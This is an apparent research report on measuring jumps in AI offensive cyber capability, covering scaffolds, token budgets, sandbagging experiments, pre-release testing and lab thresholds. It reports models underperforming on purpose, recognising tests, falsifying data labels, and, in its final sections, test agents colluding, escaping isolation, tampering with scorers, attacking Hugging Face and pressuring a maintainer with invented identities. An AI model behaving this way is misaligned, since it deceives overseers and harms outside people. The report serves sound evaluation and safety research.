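The calculation assumes that the attacker can recognise a success, which is easy with an exploit because the code either gives access or does not. Being able to recognise success matters a lot in other tasks too. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, letting models submit further answers raised their scores by 25 points when they learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points otherwise.

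If the 1% is an average over targets that the model either always or never breaks into, repeated attempts on the same target are usually wasted. But a criminal who doesn't care whom they rob can try 200 different targets chosen at random, and the chance of at least one success is again about 87%.

Many short attempts can't always replace a single long attempt. No model in AISI's tests completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would therefore all have failed, while one attempt of 100 million tokens might have succeeded.

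### Refusals and further training

When a model refuses some tasks in a test, evaluators can often easily calculate the most that those refusals could have lowered its score. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 solved about 6% of the tasks that it did not refuse. At the same rate, it would have solved about two of the 36 that it refused. Even if it had solved all 36, its total would have been 90, well below Mythos Preview's 157, so refusals can't explain the gap.

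Fine-tuning is harder to account for. Davidson and colleagues found that it usually cost less than 1% of the original training, so many more people could afford it than could train a model from scratch. AISI's token studies and ExploitBench tested models as their developers supplied them, so they don't estimate how much further training would add to offensive capability. Further training matters most for open-weight models, because anyone with suitable computers can do it. An outsider can fine-tune a closed model only with the developer's permission or stolen weights. Separately, evaluators fine-tune models to uncover deliberate underperformance.

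### Splitting the gain

Testing both models in both scaffolds separates the two contributions. These scores are hypothetical:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold | Gain from the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| New model | 45% | 70% | 25 points |
| Gain from the model | 25 points | 35 points | |

A lab that tested each model once, with the best scaffold it had at the time, would see scores rise from 20% to 70%. The model accounts for 25 to 35 of those 50 points, and the scaffold for 15 to 25. These are ranges because the new model makes better use of the new scaffold. If the two gains only added up, the new model would score 60% with the new scaffold. The other 10 points come only from combining the two, and no calculation can assign them to one or the other. Splitting them equally brings the totals to 30 points for the model and 20 for the scaffold.

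The size of this joint effect depends on the scale. If the separate gains added up in log-odds instead of percentage points, they would predict a last score of about 64%, and the joint effect would be only 6 points instead of 10. When scores are close to 100%, the choice of scale can reverse the sign of the effect. With scores of 60%, 80%, 85% and 95%, the two improvements seem to weaken each other when measured in points but strengthen each other in log-odds.

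The joint effect also takes a lot of testing to establish. With 100 independent attempts for each of the four combinations, the model's average gain of 30 points has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The joint effect of 10 points has a margin of about 18 points, so it could easily be zero. Reducing that margin to 10 points would take about 325 attempts per combination.

ExploitBench provides a real example, in which the extra effort was coaching rather than a new scaffold. Without coaching, Opus 4.7 escaped V8's sandbox on none of the flaws and Mythos Preview on 21. With coaching, the figures were 1 and 27. Changing the model therefore raised the count by 21 to 26, and coaching raised it by 1 to 6.

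The Codex results can't be split in the same way, because Lee and Brumley didn't run Mythos Preview in its developer's own scaffold. Mythos Preview clearly led GPT-5.5 in the standard scaffold, but nobody knows how much better it would have done in a specialised one. Similarly, AISI and Irregular couldn't say precisely in March how much of the benefit from large budgets came from the scaffold and how much from the model, although the differences between models in similar scaffolds suggested that the model mattered.

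A new scaffold may also be a poor fit for an old model. Its developers have probably tuned it to the new model, and it may depend on skills, such as directing subagents, that the old model lacks. In that case, the old model's score in the new scaffold understates what it could achieve with a similar amount of tuning. Evaluators can reduce the problem by spending the same number of hours adapting the scaffold to each model.

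### Equal effort or maximum effort?

A fair comparison between generations requires equal effort, which can be measured in time, turns, tokens or money. ExploitGym gave every model two hours, but Lee and Brumley note that some models got through about eight times as many turns as others in that time. ExploitBench gave every model 300 turns, but an attempt by Mythos Preview cost $204 and one by GPT-5.5 cost $51. Equal tokens are a reasonable default for measuring skill, and equal money is better for estimating what an attacker could afford.

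*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends comparing models at equal budgets over a wide range, since a single budget can hide the difference between them. In its comparison on AISI's CTFs, which used very similar methods for every model, newer models solved more tasks, solved them more consistently and needed fewer tokens per solution. The gains in tasks solved and consistency were concentrated on the harder tasks. This is good evidence that much of the recent progress came from the models. But AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

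Testing two models with equal effort can still understate what both can do. AISI accepts this because keeping its 2.5-million-token cap lets it compare models over several years. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know the worst that a capable attacker could do with it, which calls for testing with the best scaffold, a very large budget and experts who keep trying new approaches. The result is still a lower bound on what the model can do, but a much closer one.

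Testing each model with maximum effort is a poor way to measure a jump. Evaluators tend to work hardest on the newest model, because its release is still being decided, and they have better tools than they had a year earlier. The old model's best score doesn't change after they stop testing it. In the hypothetical example, this makes a model's gain of 25 to 35 points look like a gain of 50.

Labs therefore need to test the new model at both levels of effort and retest the old one with the new methods. Irregular did part of this when it ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same snapshot of FrontierCyber. Retesting also shows whether an old model has become more dangerous since its release. If a new scaffold raises its score from 20% to 35%, anyone with access to the model and the scaffold can do more than the developer's original tests suggested.

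Testing all four combinations of model and scaffold costs little by the standards of AI development. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of AISI's 71 CTFs cost about $3,600 per combination, or about $14,000 for all four. ExploitBench, a more demanding test, costs about $25,000 for one round with Mythos Preview at three attempts per flaw. For outside evaluators, continued access to old models, including versions without safeguards, may be a bigger obstacle than the price.

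### Leaving a margin

Even a thorough test can't include techniques that nobody has invented yet. Davidson and colleagues propose a "safety buffer", in which a developer adds protections before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Suppose a lab considers a score of 60% dangerous on the test in the hypothetical example. The new model seems safe when it scores 45% in the old scaffold, but it scores 70% in the new one. If earlier scaffold improvements have typically added 15 to 25 points, the lab should start its protections somewhere between 35% and 45%, and the new model's score in the old scaffold would already be high enough to require them.

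A margin leads to stricter safeguards and slower releases, which hold back defenders as well as attackers. A lab that has already tested with maximum effort will also count the same gain twice if it adds a margin based on much weaker tests. The right margin depends on how far the original test fell short, which a curve of success against tokens can partly show, and on how long people will be able to use the model. A developer can retest a closed model every few months and restrict it if necessary, but the margin for an open-weight model has to cover years of new scaffolds, cheaper tokens and further training because nobody can recall it.

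Retests of old models are the best evidence for estimating the margin, because they show how much each new technique added to a model that had not changed. But the estimate will probably be too low, because recent models have gained more from larger budgets than older ones did, and the next model may gain even more.

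## Could a model hide a jump by underperforming on purpose?

Larger token budgets and better scaffolds raise a model's score only if the model is trying to do well. A model that is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) might score just as badly with ten times the tokens.

To hide a jump, such a model would only have to score about as well as people expected. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and past models have gained about ten tasks per generation:

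| | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Previous model | 40 |
| Trend's prediction for the new model | 50 |
| New model, making a full effort | 75 |
| New model, failing 25 tasks on purpose | 50 |

If a new model deliberately underperforms and solves only 50 tasks, a score that fits the trend line, analysts will record another generation of steady progress. If its successor makes a full effort and solves 80, they will credit the successor with a 30-task jump, although most of that gain came a generation earlier.

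Time horizons have the same weakness. In an earlier example, a model had a horizon of 6 hours when the trend predicted 2, which put it 7.4 months ahead. If the model could solve 95% of two-hour tasks, deliberately failing about one in six of the tasks it could solve would lower its success rate to the 80% that AISI uses. As long as it did even worse on longer tasks, its measured horizon would be about 2 hours and the 7.4-month lead would disappear.

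### Other reasons for a low score

A model is sandbagging when it could solve a task with the prompt, tools and budget it was given, but deliberately doesn't. Most low scores have more ordinary causes, such as too small a budget, a missing tool, a broken task or a refusal. A refusal usually shows in the record of the attempt.

Counting refusals as successes, as OpenAI does in its biology tests, can create a false jump. GPT-6 Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the very large rises in some reported scores mostly to safety training rather than greater capability.

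The distinction between refusal and sandbagging isn't always clear. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that training a model not to refuse might remove only its open refusals and leave it giving poor answers instead. That would be a problem for the "helpful-only" versions that evaluators use to avoid refusals. A developer could also train a model to do badly on safety tests, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions from inspectors.

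### Following instructions to fail

In early experiments, researchers told models to underperform. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper sceptical of research on AI scheming, describes the 2024 study by van der Weij and colleagues that introduced the term "sandbagging" to the field. They instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information, and it gave wrong answers to questions that it answered correctly under other instructions. They also fine-tuned models to underperform selectively, with little effect on general test results.

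Later models can also aim for a particular score. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers measured models' normal accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, then told them to hit set targets. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions hit the targets more readily. To land on a trend line deliberately, a model would need this skill and information about roughly where the line was.

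Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found a case closer to unprompted underperformance. Apollo gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and warned it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. Nobody told the model to fail, but it scored lower than it did without the warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The prompt still supplied a goal and a reason to fail, and researchers disagree about how much of this behaviour comes from confusion over conflicting instructions.

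### Password-locked models

To test whether they can catch a sandbagging model, evaluators need one whose real ability they know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues created such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained strong models to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the models' full ability without using the password.

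Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. The model already had the skill, so training only had to change which behaviour it showed. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also recovered performance on others, even when they were protected by a different password.

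The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations from a weaker model, the locked models often stayed well below their full ability, however many they saw. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own better attempts, could recover most of the missing ability if the initial demonstrations were good enough.

### AISI's auditing game

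AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI then tested whether evaluators could identify sandbaggers without being told which models they were. Taylor and colleagues describe a game between two teams. The red team prepared five models and trained two of them, called Cedar and Oak, to sandbag by imitating a model with about a ninth as many parameters. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of test, while Oak underperformed only on the InterCode-CTF puzzles. The other three models were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to attract suspicion.

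The blue team first had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without training the models. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and one sandbagger, and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the other sandbagger.

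One of the honest models was a copy of a small public model, padded with extra layers that did nothing. Because it looked large, the blue team expected more of it and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. Evaluators expecting a jump could likewise conclude that a model is sandbagging when it is really no better than its predecessor.

The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It caught Cedar and cleared one of the honest models, but changed its mind about Oak, which it had correctly suspected before. Its final score was two out of five. It ran out of time to train any model on the CTF puzzles, and Taylor and colleagues think doing so would have exposed Oak.

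Probes gave the right signal on Cedar, but the odd habits also set them off on an honest model, so the blue team didn't trust the probes. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that probes also generalise poorly from one type of deception to another.

Tice and colleagues proposed a different method, which adds random noise to a model's parameters. Noise normally makes a model worse, but it may disrupt the sandbagging before it damages the skill, so that the score rises. When Taylor and colleagues tried this after the game, the best score with noise averaged 9% above the original for models that were sandbagging and 4% above it for those that weren't. Some improvement is likely even in an honest model, because the method keeps the best of many varying scores. Noise had roughly doubled the scores of models that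 were merely told to sandbag.

### What fine-tuning reveals and what it teaches

A single demonstration of the task restored full performance in both sandbagging models. On the CTF puzzles, it raised Oak's score by 35 points. The password that turns off Oak's sandbagging raised the score by only 13 points, so most of the gain from the demonstration cannot have come from removing the sandbagging. The demonstration may also have taught Oak something about the puzzles or the tools, or fixed an ordinary elicitation problem. An evaluator without the password could have attributed all 35 points to sandbagging and overestimated it nearly threefold.

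The game's tic-tac-toe test is the clearest example of training that teaches a model something new instead of revealing what it could already do. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration. Most models rose to nearly 100%, whether or not they had been underperforming on purpose. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on a solution to one exploit-building task might learn a trick that works on several others.

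A lab that fine-tunes only its newest model can create a false jump. It should train the previous model on the same examples and compare the gains. If training adds 20 points to the old model and 22 to the new one, the results show little sign of a hidden ability. If it adds 20 and 50, the new model may have been holding back, although it may also learn faster from the same examples.

The demonstrations need to resemble the test. Training Cedar on a science question raised its CTF score by 17 points, but training Oak on other kinds of task did not improve its CTF score, because its sandbagging was too selective for the training to carry over. For tests of offensive capability, labs would therefore need records of working exploits or completed attacks, which take experts a long time to produce.

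### When there is no good teacher

A new model that has made a jump may be better at the task than anyone available to demonstrate it, and its predecessor can supply only weaker examples. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with models trained to sandbag on mathematics, science and programming. When the supervisor was much weaker than the model, fine-tuning on its examples broke the sandbagging but didn't restore full performance. Reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the model to exploit flaws in the grading. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reliably recovered the hidden ability.

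This is encouraging for exploit-building tests, where programs can check success fairly reliably, leaving less room to game the grading. But The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* points out that the study used short, single-step tasks. An attack on a simulated network can last for days and has many more places to fail.

Reinforcement learning also works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write faulty code whenever it saw a sign of a safety test. It succeeded about 65% of the time normally and 20% when the sign was present. Reinforcement learning barely improved the lower rate in the most strongly trained version, but fine-tuning on good examples from a smaller model restored full performance after about a hundred training steps. On biology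 questions, ten steps raised another model from 80% to 98%.

Jang and colleagues also examined leading models that nobody had trained to resist. Some reasoned explicitly about holding back when they had enough information about their training, but the main thing missing was a tendency to act on such plans.

Ryd and colleagues demonstrated a more basic limit of training. A model that can tell training from deployment can perform well while evaluators train it, then go back to sandbagging. Evaluators would still see the high scores during training if the training tasks were as hard as the test.

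In all these studies, researchers trained the models to underperform. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might be easier to catch, because it might have to reason about what to do, or harder, because it might adapt to attempts to expose it. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* concludes that sandbagging is much harder to prevent in some domains than in others, but that careful countermeasures should reduce the risk substantially.

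### What GPT-6 Astra can do and what it has done

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to, could underperform on tests without being detected. This does not show that Astra has underperformed on any test without being told to, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade detection.

There is less evidence about unprompted behaviour. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research in tests that did not ask for sabotage. When Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. These results show that recent models sometimes deceive without being told to, and that Astra did so far less often than its predecessor, though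 falsifying data is different from deliberately failing a hacking test.

Apollo nevertheless warned against reading much into the low rate, because it had only three days for its tests and Astra often recognised that it was being tested. The AI policy newsletter Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying that he fears Astra is sandbagging on safety-related tasks it dislikes, though he was not referring to tests of offensive capability.

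### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently without deliberately scoring badly. It may give up early because it suspects the task is impossible, or attack more boldly because it believes the target is fake. OpenAI saw Astra reason about whether some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks were impossible by design. In simulations of difficult security tests, AISI found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were real. AISI could not yet tell how much this influenced Astra's attacks on targets outside the test.

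Awareness of being tested seems to be rising from one generation to the next. At the same reasoning effort, Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 27.7%. At Astra's maximum effort, the figure was 50.6%. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks in a simulator. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. These figures count only what the models wrote down, so they may miss some cases.

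OpenAI suggests treating results like contaminated ones when a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored. This makes sense for tests of how a model chooses to behave, where recognising the test can change the result, but it would be too strict for tests of offensive capability. A CTF openly asks for a flag, so every generation can tell that it is a test, and a working exploit demonstrates capability whether or not the model recognised the test. Awareness distorts a comparison between generations only if the new model responds to it differently from the old one.

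*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a way to check whether a model underperforms on purpose. The researchers took harmless questions that the model had answered correctly and asked them again, with a note saying that the questions came from a dangerous-capability test. A drop in the score suggests that the model holds back when it believes its abilities would look dangerous. The comparison also needs a second run without the note, because some of the original correct answers will have been lucky. A model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly will fail about a fifth of the selected ones the second time, even if it never holds back.

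### How to look for a missing jump

Developers can check whether the test score conflicts with other evidence. For example, a strong model should seldom fail tasks that weaker models solve easily. In the example at the start of this section, if the 25 deliberate failures were spread at random over the 75 tasks the model could solve, they would include about a third of the easiest ones. But odd failures often have innocent causes, since newer models commonly do worse than their predecessors on some tasks. A normal pattern of failures doesn't rule out sandbagging either. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found that comparing results on easy and hard questions missed small models trained to sandbag, and that fine-tuning them on examples without the trigger recovered none of the lost performance.

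GPT-6 Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's evasion tests, despite its gains elsewhere. Such patterns are hard to interpret because a model could be hiding its progress in evasion, though the simpler explanation is that it made none. Training both models on a few similar tasks would be a better test than studying the scores further.

Developers can also compare the CTF score with measurements from training, such as how well the model predicts unfamiliar text and how often it succeeds on practice tasks. If both have improved much faster than usual while the CTF score has stayed on trend, developers should find out why. The model may have memorised the practice tasks, or its general progress may not have carried over to security. This check would be weaker if the model also held back during training, as in Jang and colleagues' experiments.

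Testing several checkpoints can show when a discrepancy began. If the CTF score rises for months and then falls while coding scores keep rising, the developer can look at what changed in training between the checkpoints before and after the drop. A new round of safety training that makes the model refuse more would also lower the CTF score, so the developer needs to check the records for refusals first. A model that had been holding back since the earliest checkpoint tested would show no such drop.

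Evaluators can also search those records for signs of sandbagging. *Sandbagging*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card, reports that the company had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check 1,000 test transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview for signs such as deliberate inaccuracy. Of these, 403 came from the final model and 597 from a helpful-only version, which Anthropic used for biology because refusals are common there. The sample of 403 was large enough that, if 1% of the final model's transcripts had contained visible sandbagging, it would have had a 98% chance of including at least one of them. But Sonnet 4.6 could find only sandbagging that left a trace, and in AISI's game Cedar left none that the blue team could recognise.

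A jump is harder for a model to hide after deployment. Thousands of customers use the model for real work, with tools and prompts that the developer never thought of, and a model that held back on all of it would be much less useful. If customers regularly use it to find vulnerabilities that the tests suggested were beyond it, the test results were too low. But by then attackers may also have access, and this evidence can't distinguish a model that underperformed on purpose from testers who failed to draw out its full ability.

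### How much does sandbagging matter now?

Sandbagging is probably a minor source of error for the models of 2026. GPT-6 Astra did so well on its tests that OpenAI placed it in the company's highest risk category, which a model hiding its offensive capability would presumably avoid. By comparison, a larger token budget alone can change a time horizon by as much as about a year of progress does.

If GPT-5.6 Sol had underperformed on purpose, Astra's jump could have looked too large, but Sol seems to have been trying to succeed, even by cheating. OpenAI planted a second flag in the equipment around some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, where the model was not supposed to look. At maximum reasoning effort and without its usual safeguards, Sol made a substantial attempt to steal that flag in 55.4% of runs. Astra never attacked the planted flag, so its effort has to be judged from its scores.

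A model that sets a record has shown what it can do, whatever its motives, so the concern about deliberate underperformance applies to low scores. That concern is growing because OpenAI's findings on Astra mean evaluators can no longer assume that a model is unable to underperform convincingly. If a successor to Astra scores no better than the trend predicts, that score alone will not be good evidence that there was no jump. The developer will also need to fine-tune both generations on the same good examples and see whether the new model gains much more.

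## Can a lab detect a jump before release?

A developer that discovers a jump before release can delay the model, limit who may use it or strengthen its safeguards. Forecasts from smaller models could give the earliest warning, followed by tests on checkpoints during training, tests before the company's own staff use the model, and tests by outside groups before release. Later tests are usually more accurate, but they leave less time to act. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each recognised before release that they had an unusually dangerous model, but measuring how far it was ahead of earlier models took longer.

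### Forecasts and checkpoints

A lab can look for signs of a jump by training small models with its new method and comparing them with small models trained the old way. If the new method does better at a small size, it may also do better at full size. The lab can learn more from this than from extending a trend line, which can't predict a jump because a jump is a departure from the line. AISI stresses that its time-horizon curve is not a prediction.

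However, a lab may learn nothing from comparing small models trained the old and new ways, because small models solve so few hard tasks. Suppose the new method triples the odds of solving a task, a gain of 1.1 in log-odds. GPT-6 Astra gained about as much over GPT-5.6 Sol in Irregular's bug hunts. If a small model trained the old way solves 2% of the tasks, one trained the new way will solve about 6%. On a test of 100 tasks, chance would produce a difference at least that large more than a quarter of the time. At full size, the same gain might raise the score from 36% to 63%, which would be easy to detect. To detect the jump earlier, the lab would need to give partial credit or run far more attempts, and it would have to assume that the method helps large models as much as small ones.

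A model's general ability is another clue to a jump in offensive capability. According to gentic.news, AISI warned when it tested GPT-5.5 that offensive capability was emerging from general improvements in AI. If a new model is unexpectedly good at programming and long tasks, the lab has a reason to run its hardest security tests early. AISI used similar reasoning in 2024, when it concentrated its testing on systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models.

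By testing checkpoints, the lab can measure the full-size model during training. If it tests every four weeks and needs a week for the results, it may learn of a sudden gain up to five weeks late. More frequent testing shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. If each test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly signalling a jump, ten tests have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring two alarms in a row reduces this to about 2%, but the lab must then wait for another test before it acts.

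A low score at a checkpoint is weak evidence about the finished model, because later training may teach the model to use tools better or to work for longer without losing track of the task. Labs therefore also test near the end of training, before their own staff get access. For Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that the model had to pass before internal use, then restricted its use for a period before more employees could use it as a coding agent. Alignment tests measure how a model behaves, so they could miss a jump in capability, but the restricted period gives the company time to find one while few people have access.

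### Mythos Preview: a large gain with nothing to measure it

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview internally for about a month before giving it to the members of Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Its staff had the model search for zero-days and build exploits for them. Cheng and colleagues write that the staff were most concerned about the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into partial exploits and then combine these into complete attacks. This was one of the main reasons Anthropic restricted access.

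Anthropic could see that the gain was large, but no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure it. ExploitBench and ExploitGym were published in the weeks after the release, and Epoch AI estimated in June that the model was 7 months ahead of the trend. The model's successes against real software were enough for a decision about access, because that decision depended on what the model could do and hardly at all on how it compared with the trend.

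AISI (2026) published the first outside evaluation of Mythos Preview on 13 April, six days after the restricted release. The results were misleading because the testers had used the early checkpoint. This is partly why GPT-5.5 seemed to match Mythos Preview soon afterwards. According to gentic.news, GPT-5.5 completed the full attack on The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in three.

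AISI's results for the newer, stronger checkpoint came only in May. That version completed The Last Ones twice as often as the early one.

Outside testers who get a model early can warn people sooner, but they test a weaker version than the one the developer will release. Waiting for the final version would make the result more accurate but leave less time to use it. The testers could instead run every test on an early checkpoint and repeat a few on the final version. Ten repeat runs of The Last Ones would cost about $850 at Claude Opus 4.6's prices, and a few times that for a more expensive model.

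### GPT-6 Astra: four weeks' notice

OpenAI had more warning with Astra. After several days of tests in early August, staff concluded that they couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the company's highest risk level. OpenAI announced this the next day.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days before or after release |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out Critical | 28 before |
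| 7 August | OpenAI announces this and tightens its controls | 27 before |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run for future versions | 6 before |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical | 2 before |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins the release | – |
| 28 September | AISI reports how Astra behaved in simulated supply-chain attacks | 25 after |
| 1 December | AISI reports that Astra solved Zero Energy | 89 after |

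By 1 September, OpenAI knew that Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, that it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on newly published flaws, and that it had broken into a hardened browser and operating system. This was good evidence of a jump in finding and exploiting flaws. Evidence about a defended network came only with Zero Energy, nearly three months after the release. AISI (2026) also found after the release that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people will install. This finding concerns the model's behaviour, so it does not make the jump in capability larger, but it does affect how dangerous the jump is.

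A pause in AISI's testing probably explains part of the delay. The institute stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an incident in late July and resumed most of its testing around 1 October, four weeks after Astra's release. A public institute's own tests are a valuable check on a developer, but AISI could not fully provide that check when OpenAI made its decision.

A government can also keep outside testers away. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told *Politico* that this was the policy for every new frontier model. American testers could still find a jump, but they lack AISI's records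 of how earlier models did on its private tests. Those records are among the longest available.

Tests before release can lead a lab to cancel a model's release. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes how OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on alignment tests. The model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. No company has announced cancelling a release because of a jump in offensive capability alone.

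### What triggers a lab's safety rules

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches Critical if it can find zero-days and build working exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Neither condition includes a number, so applying them takes judgement. OpenAI based its decision on benchmarks and on experts' tests against one browser and one operating system. A strict reader might want successful attacks on more than two hardened systems before agreeing that Astra could attack "many" of them, especially as Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, but another company could apply the same conditions to the same results and decide that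 its model was below the threshold.

The threshold is also a level of capability, regardless of the rate of progress. All the Critical safeguards apply to a model that reaches it, even through a small improvement, but none apply to a model that jumps ahead by a year and stops just short. This makes sense for deciding how to protect a particular model, but it is less helpful for planning, because a jump below the threshold may mean that the next model will cross it much sooner than expected.

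Once OpenAI could not rule out a Critical designation for Astra, it isolated its test environments, restricted network and tool access, strengthened the protection of the model's weights and monitored every use of Astra as an agent. It also paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI needed another 25 days to gather the evidence to confirm the designation.

Acting on suspicion can be sensible for a lab even though the precautions will often turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose one new model in ten has made a dangerous jump, and a quick test flags 90% of those models but also 20% of the others. Out of 100 models, the test will flag 9 dangerous ones and 18 harmless ones, so two thirds of the alarms will be false. A lab that takes precautions after every alarm will delay 18 harmless models for a few weeks and miss one dangerous model. If the lab waited for slower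 tests to confirm each alarm, it would handle the 9 flagged dangerous models without extra protection in the meantime.

Anthropic applied the same principle in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal threshold for offensive cyber capability at that time and treated it as an area for investigation. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 had a cyber threshold, which a model would reach if it enabled an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks. This threshold is probably lower than OpenAI's Critical threshold, because a model might give an amateur that much help long before it could defeat hardened targets by itself.

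The early versions of both documents also specified when to repeat the tests. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of improvements in elicitation. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. If effective compute grows tenfold in a year, a fourfold increase represents about 7 months of ordinary progress and a sixfold increase about 9. A gain as large as Mythos Preview's 7-month lead could therefore fit between two tests. Both companies have since revised their rules, but any schedule based on compute has this weakness, because during a jump capability grows faster than compute would suggest.

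### How testing became hazardous

In tests of offensive capability, a model tries to break into a target, and in July 2026 several models attacked targets outside the test. The most serious case, which did not involve Astra, began when OpenAI ran ExploitGym with agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted several days. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the agents compromised four services in total and got past the restrictions that should have kept them off the internet.

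The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it or tamper with it. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their own runs. Wijk and his colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, found that agents sometimes risked failing their own task to gather information for the other agents.

Such behaviour harms outsiders and also ruins the measurement. The agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone, so their runs were no longer the independent attempts that pass@k and error bars depend on. A score from these runs would be a poor measure of what a single agent could do with its own budget. An evaluator also couldn't fully trust the transcripts.

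OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks to make its systems more secure. It believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. But evaluators switch such safeguards off, so the most accurate tests of offensive capability are also among the riskiest to run.

AISI had its own incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attacked two cyber ranges, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters off. In ten runs, nine using Claude Mythos 5 and one using GPT-5.6 Sol, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

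AISI's staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had started three days earlier. They had general security monitoring but nothing designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran. Some of the prompts were also misconfigured, which misled the agent into treating actions beyond the task's intended scope as the only way to solve it. In older tests, a broken task only made the score less accurate. When a persistent model has an open connection, a broken task can push it towards real targets, although some agents in these runs misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

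The number of bad runs is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 behaves this way because, as in the Hugging Face attack, one run influenced the next. One agent left public messages offering to work with others, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

Other testers had simpler containment failures. OpenAI reports that a configuration mistake gave models internet access during CTF-style tests that Irregular meant to run offline. Anthropic paused outside cyber testing after Claude found and used a connection that a tester had left open by mistake. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* lists the controls Anthropic added before it resumed. Testers now give the model explicit limits and check that the environment is isolated, and automatic monitors can end a run before the model takes an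 unauthorised action.

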